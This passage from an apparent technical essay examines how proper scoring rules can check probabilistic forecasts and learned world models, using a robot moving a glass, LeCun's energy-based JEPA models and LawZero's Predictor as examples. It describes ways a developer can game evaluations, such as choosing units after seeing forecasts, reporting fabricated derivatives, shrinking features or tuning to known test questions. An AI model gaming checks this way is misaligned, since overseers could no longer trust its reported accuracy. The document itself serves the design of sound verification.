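For a single quantity, the choice of units does not affect the ranking. Waghmare and Ziegel note that measuring wind speed in knots instead of kilometers per hour leads to the same assessment under the CRPS. The change multiplies every CRPS by the same factor. It also multiplies every Hyvärinen score by a common factor, the inverse square of the CRPS factor.

Units start to matter when a checker adds up penalties for quantities with different spreads. Suppose temperature has a standard deviation of 1 degree in a coastal town and 10 degrees in an inland one. Two forecasters, Carol and Dan, both report the right standard deviations. Carol's mean is off by 0.5 degrees on the coast and 10 degrees inland, and Dan's is off by 1 degree on the coast and 5 degrees inland. Each forecaster is therefore off by half a standard deviation in one town and a full standard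 deviation in the other.

| Rule | Carol's total excess | Dan's total excess |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 0.625 | 0.625 |
| CRPS | 2.78 | 0.97 |
| Hyvärinen | 0.13 | 0.50 |

The CRPS total depends mostly on the inland town, where Dan does better, and the Hyvärinen total depends almost entirely on the coast, where Carol does better. Buchweitz and colleagues give a general version of this example, with the quadratic score in place of the Hyvärinen score. If each town's temperature were measured in units of its own standard deviation, Carol and Dan would tie under all three rules. Waghmare and Ziegel describe a scaled version of the CRPS that Bolin and Wallin designed to correct the same imbalance.

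A forecaster can exploit the imbalance by skipping occasions. If she forecasts only for the coast, her average CRPS will look better than that of an equally skilled forecaster who covers both towns. Missing forecasts are common. In one analysis that Buchweitz and colleagues cite, only 28 of 71 forecasters of Covid-19 deaths submitted full forecasts for at least 60 percent of the weeks.

Applying a nonlinear function to the outcome can change the ranking even for a single quantity. Suppose the outcome in the first example was the natural logarithm of a river's flow, and the checker scores the flow instead. This multiplies every forecaster's density at a given outcome by the same number, so the differences between logarithmic penalties stay the same and B still wins.

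The other two rankings change. The slope of the log density with respect to flow equals the slope with respect to log flow minus 1, all divided by the flow. The Hyvärinen excess therefore divides each squared difference between slopes by the square of the flow, which gives low flows far more weight. B now ranks ahead, with an excess of 2.2 against A's 10.4. B also moves narrowly ahead under the CRPS, with an excess of 0.322 against A's 0.329.

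### What the checker has to fix in advance

A checker who chooses the outcome variable after seeing the forecasts could therefore make either A or B win under the Hyvärinen score. To prevent this, the checker has to announce the rule, the outcome variables and their units before the forecasts arrive. If there are several outcomes, the checker should also announce which occasions count and whether the outcomes will be scored jointly or in sequence.

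Dawid and Musio see no clear theoretical grounds for preferring one homogeneous rule to another, and chose the Hyvärinen score for its simplicity. If the checker knows what decision depends on the forecast, the penalty can instead be the loss that results from taking the action that looks best under the forecast. This rule is proper, because no forecast leads to a lower average loss than the true distribution does. It isn't strictly proper, since many forecasts lead to the same action.

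In *Decision-Aware Training for Sample-Based Generative Models*, Raeth and Ludwig (2026) combine such a rule with the energy score, which makes the total strictly proper. They tested it on simulated outcomes with two peaks, where the costly peak had an average weight of 40 percent. A model trained with the energy score alone gave that peak too little weight, and adding the decision cost moved the weight toward the correct value. A model trained with the decision cost alone still chose good actions, but its forecast distribution degenerated.

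Finding the best action under a forecast requires its probabilities or samples from it. If a forecaster publishes only an energy function, scoring by decision losses therefore brings back the problem of computing Z or drawing good samples.

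## What the rules can check in a learned world model

A world model that guides actions takes the present state s and an action a, and forecasts the next state s′. The weather models described earlier do the same without the action. If the developer publishes an energy function E, the forecast density is

q(s′ | s, a) = exp(−E(s, a, s′)) / Z(s, a).

In a learned world model, the normalizing constant Z is an integral over all possible next states, so each combination of state and action has its own Z. A checker scores the model's forecast for each recorded move and averages the penalties, so the average covers only the states and actions in the record. If a robot has only moved slowly, no scoring rule can show whether the model is right about fast moves.

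### What the developer has to disclose

| Rule | The developer discloses | The checker computes | How an event's probability can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic score | A normalized density for every state and action | Minus the log density at the actual next state | A rare event can be far too unlikely at little cost |
| Hyvärinen score | An energy function, or the derivatives of one | First and second derivatives at the actual next state | Separated regions can have the wrong weights |
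| Energy score | A sampler that the checker can run | Distances from samples to the next state, and between samples | Rare events and correlations can be wrong at little cost |
| Noise-contrastive test | An energy function and a stated log Z for every state and action | How well the stated density separates real next states from artificial ones | The density can be wrong wherever the noise never lands |

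In every case, the developer has to commit to the whole model before anyone sees the outcomes. If she instead waited until afterward and supplied only the derivatives of the log density at each outcome, she could report a slope of zero and a second derivative of −1,000,000. Her Hyvärinen penalty would then be −1,000,000, even though no model of hers has those derivatives. She could also make up an enormous density at each outcome.

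Anyone who has the model can compute these values themselves. For the logarithmic score, they must also confirm that the density integrates to one, which may require computing the normalizing constant Z.

### A rare failure

Suppose a robot arm moves a glass across a table, and a sensor measures the height of the glass one second later, with a normally distributed error of 1 centimeter. The glass falls to the floor, 80 centimeters below, once in 100,000 slow moves and once in 1,000 fast moves. The developer's model is right except that its probability of a fall is one in 100,000 at both speeds.

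The table shows her excess score on fast moves, and how many fast moves it takes for the expected difference from the true distribution to reach twice its standard error.

| Rule | Excess score | Fast moves needed |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 0.0036 nats | about 6,500 |
| Energy | 0.000077 centimeters | about 17,000 |
| Hyvärinen | below 10⁻³⁴⁰ | no feasible number |
| Noise-contrastive, with half the noise at floor height | 0.0036 nats | about 6,500 |

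Watching the glass fall a thousand times would not noticeably change the checker's excess Hyvärinen score, because the score hardly responds to the weights of separated regions. The noise-contrastive test works here only because the checker thought to put noise at floor height.

For a single move, the model's probability for any event is off by at most 0.1 percentage points. Over 1,000 fast moves, though, the chance of at least one fall is 63 percent, while the model's estimate is 1 percent. The error can also change what the robot does. Suppose a glass costs 10 dollars and a fast move saves time worth half a cent. The true expected loss from a fast move is 1 cent, so the arm should move slowly. The loss computed from the model is a hundredth of a cent, so a planner that relies on the model will choose to move fast.

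The checker also has to choose which actions to test. If only 1 percent of the recorded moves are fast, he needs about 650,000 moves to expose the error with the logarithmic score. He can avoid needing so many by ordering the robot to make fast moves.

### Choosing actions by comparing energies

Yann LeCun, whose company AMI Labs builds world models, has argued for two decades that a system can usually choose well without normalized probabilities. LeCun and Huang (2005), in *Loss Functions for Discriminative Training of Energy-Based Models*, describe a decision as comparing the energies of the possible answers and choosing the one with the lowest, which doesn't require Z. LeCun, Chopra and colleagues (2006), in *A Tutorial on Energy-Based Learning*, give the example of a robot that has to steer left, steer right or go straight. The correct choice must have the lowest energy, but it doesn't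 matter how much higher the others are. They conclude that probabilistic modeling "should be avoided when the application does not require it".

According to the tutorial, a model can pick the best answer, rank two answers or flag an implausible one using energies alone, but it needs conditional probabilities when its output goes to a human decision maker or to a separately built system. Energies are "uncalibrated", so their units are arbitrary and two separately trained models may use different scales. LeCun and colleagues say that the only consistent way to calibrate energies for such combinations is to turn the energies of all possible outputs into a normalized distribution. In slides from December 2004, LeCun (2004) had acknowledged that energy-based models lack simple compositionality, but argued that this does not matter if the whole system is trained end to end.

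An outside checker is a human who takes no part in that training and wants to use the model's output for his own purpose, which according to the tutorial requires probabilities. The planner has the same difficulty if its world model was trained separately. To weigh a rare fall against a small saving of time, it needs the chance of a fall at each speed. It cannot get this by comparing the energies of a fall at the two speeds, because each speed has its own Z. A defender of LeCun's view can reply that a system trained end to end could learn to prefer slow moves without representing the chance of a fall. The checker could then test the system's choices, but there would be no probability for him to check.

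LeCun has since become more firmly opposed to probabilistic models. LeCun (2025) calls them intractable for high-dimensional continuous data. That is a fair description of computing most densities, but weather models already produce useful samples of states with tens of millions of numbers. In *World Models*, an April 2026 lecture at Brown University, LeCun (2026) advised researchers to abandon probabilistic models in favor of energy-based ones. He wants world models to predict the result of an action in an abstract representation that leaves out unpredictable detail. A planner would then search for actions with a low task cost, subject to further costs that act as safety guardrails. In September 2026 he still called predicting pixels a false problem, according to Leiphone's *Yann LeCun 万字演讲* (2026).

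The best evidence for this approach comes from robots. *World Modeling Workshop 2026* (2026), an attendee's notes on a meeting in Montreal, describes a planner that samples many action sequences, predicts the features each would lead to, and picks the sequence whose predicted features are closest to those of a goal image. The planner took 16 seconds per planning step, compared with more than four minutes for a model that generates video. *LeWAM* (Balestriero, 2026) reports that a newer model of this kind raised the success rate on tasks with a lot of physical contact from 28.6 to 89.7 percent.

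These large gains support the claim that comparing predicted outcomes is often enough to act well. But they are weak evidence about rare failures, because a failure that happens once in 1,000 attempts hardly changes a success rate of 90 percent.

According to the workshop notes, LeCun considers guardrails "safe by construction" because the planner enforces them while it chooses an action. But the planner applies these guardrails to predicted states. If the world model predicts a single height for the glass and minimizes squared error, its best prediction for a fast move is 0.08 centimeters below the table height, so a guardrail against dropping the glass would not stop the move. LeCun also allows predictors that produce a range of outcomes. The guardrail could then account for falls, but only as often as the predictor produces them, and a checker can test that frequency as a probability.

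### Calibrated probabilities for statements

LawZero, a nonprofit that Yoshua Bengio launched in Montreal in 2025, is designing a system to estimate probabilities. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, the input is the statement that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030, and the output is 0.05. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) sets out the theory. The system's central component, called the Predictor, receives a statement y and a context x and returns Q(y | x), an estimate of the Bayesian posterior P(y | x). This posterior is the probability of y given x after updating a broad prior over causal models on a fixed data set. The data set records most text as a claim that someone made, so the Predictor has to infer whether the claim is true.

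Each query is a yes-or-no question, which avoids a sum over all possible worlds, but the answers may contradict each other. Bengio and colleagues accept that in practice the Predictor will never exactly represent one consistent distribution. It might, for example, give "the glass falls and breaks" a higher probability than "the glass falls".

The training objective J is a weighted average of losses on individual queries. It must be zero when Q equals the posterior P on every query and positive otherwise. Queries about harm must receive at least a set share of the weight, and the training signal must not depend on what happens when the system releases its answers. If every query has some weight, the average of (Q − P)², which is the excess Brier score with the posterior in place of the truth, is one of many losses that would meet the first condition. Nobody can compute it directly, because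 the posterior is intractable.

The argument that the Predictor will be accurate rests on several assumptions:

- At least one causal model in the class is correct, and the data become informative enough to identify what can be learned about it.
- The best explanations of the data involve facts about the world, and not only what people say.
- The Predictor interprets statements as intended.
- As training continues, Q comes within a shrinking margin of the posterior on all but a vanishing share of the queries that arise in use.

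The last assumption is most of what a checker would want to verify. It also allows the error about the glass. If the posterior chance of a fall is 0.001 and the Predictor states 0.00001, the difference is only 0.00099, which a margin of 0.01 would allow. Bengio and colleagues have a second criterion, epistemic caution, which counts a failure when Q is below ρ/2 although the posterior is above ρ. This error counts as a failure if ρ is 0.0005, but not if ρ is 0.01.

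They use the last assumption to prove that such failures become rare at every level of ρ, but warn that the Predictor may still be overconfident on some rare queries after any finite amount of training. Bengio was less guarded in his talk, according to the workshop notes, saying that people can trust the system if it is highly confident that an action is not dangerous.

The posterior offers some protection when failures are missing from the data. If 0.1 percent of fast moves end in a fall, there is a 37 percent chance that 1,000 of them include no fall. Maximum likelihood would then estimate the chance of a fall as zero. Bayes' rule, with a prior that treats every possible rate as equally likely, gives 1/1,002, or about 0.1 percent. This protection comes from the prior, and a prior that strongly favored safe arms would give a much lower figure.

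LawZero also plans a guardrail, which withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the log odds of harm by more than a set threshold. Log odds are a sensible scale for rare harms. If the guardrail compared a fast move with a slow one, the true log odds would rise by 4.6, a hundredfold increase in the odds. But the guardrail uses the Predictor's estimates, so with the faulty model of the glass, it would calculate an increase of zero.

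Bengio and colleagues prove a bound on the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor. The bound is the product of the largest share of dangerous Predictors among randomly initialized ones with similar loss and the factor by which training might raise that share. They argue that both numbers are small, because serious harm would require many coordinated errors that training does not reward. They also say that neither number can be computed directly in practice. They exclude mistakes caused by too little data or computation, such as a single wrong probability for a falling glass.

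LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes the result as a formal case that rests on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check* reported in November 2026 that the system was still being built.

### When the model predicts learned features

The models that LeCun favors use a joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. An encoder turns each observation, such as a camera image, into a list of numbers called features. A predictor then forecasts the next features from the present ones and the action:

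z = enc(s), ẑ′ = pred(z, a), loss = |ẑ′ − enc(s′)|².

*LeWorldModel* (2026) trains its encoder and predictor together from raw pixels, so the encoder helps set the predictor's target. Researchers use the term "collapse" for an encoder that turns every image into the same list of numbers. As *CF-JEPA* (2026) explains, such an encoder brings the loss to zero and removes all information about the environment.

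Replacing the squared error with a proper scoring rule does not solve the problem. Suppose a feature follows a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, and the model forecasts that distribution exactly. If the developer then divides the feature by 1,000, her expected penalty falls under all three rules, although she has learned nothing new about the world:

| Rule | Original feature | Feature divided by 1,000 |
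|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 1.42 | −5.49 |
| CRPS | 0.56 | 0.00056 |
| Hyvärinen | −0.5 | −500,000 |

*Equilibrium World Models* (2026) describes one way to prevent collapse, called SIGReg, which pushes the features to spread out like a normal distribution with the same variance in every direction. This fixes the scale of the features but does not determine what information they contain. *Spectral-Target Physical Latent Structuring for JEPA-Style World Models* (2026) gives an example with two balls, of which the robot controls one. Planning requires the positions of both. After training with SIGReg, the features were well spread out but did not reflect where the controlled ball was. The distance between two images' features had a correlation of 0.40 with the change in the other ball's position, but only −0.0008 with the change in the controlled ball's position. *AVL-JEPA* (2026) treats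 this selective loss of information as a separate problem from total collapse.

LeCun regards discarding information as a strength. In the workshop notes, he compares it to the gas laws, which predict pressure from temperature and ignore the state of every molecule. This is a good argument about how to build a model that predicts well, but discarding information makes checking harder when the developer's encoder determines which details are ignored. An encoder that tracks the arm but not the glass produces the same features whether or not the glass falls. A forecast of those features can have an excess score of zero under a strictly proper rule and contain no information about falls. Merging outcomes never increases the logarithmic excess, so an encoder can hide a forecaster's errors but cannot add to them.

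Freezing the encoder before the test prevents the developer from shrinking the features and lets the checker fairly compare two predictors that use the same encoder. The checker still cannot test anything that the encoder left out.

The remedy is to score an outcome that the checker chooses and anyone can observe, such as whether a scale under the tabletop still registers the glass one second after the move. The developer can keep her features and add a component that turns the predicted features into a probability for this event. Because the outcome is yes or no, the Brier score, the logarithmic score and the usual calibration tests all work. The model doesn't have to predict pixels, so this also answers LeCun's main objection to generative models. If the encoder has discarded whether the arm holds the glass firmly, the stated probability cannot reflect it, and the model will score worse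 than one that kept it.

A direct question also makes rare failures easier to test. A checker who suspects that the true chance of a fall is one in 1,000 can bet against the developer's figure of one in 100,000. A fall multiplies his money by 100, and each safe move reduces it by about 0.1 percent. If his suspicion is correct, there is an 80 percent chance that the first fall comes within about 1,600 fast moves. His money then passes twenty times its starting value, and he can reject the model at the 5 percent level.

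A good result shows that the model is accurate only on the questions the checker asked. A model that is accurate about the glass may be wrong about whether the arm will hit a person. A developer who knows the exact questions during training can make the model accurate on those and neglect the rest. The checker can prevent this by publishing a long list of possible questions and drawing the test questions at random after the developer has committed to a model.
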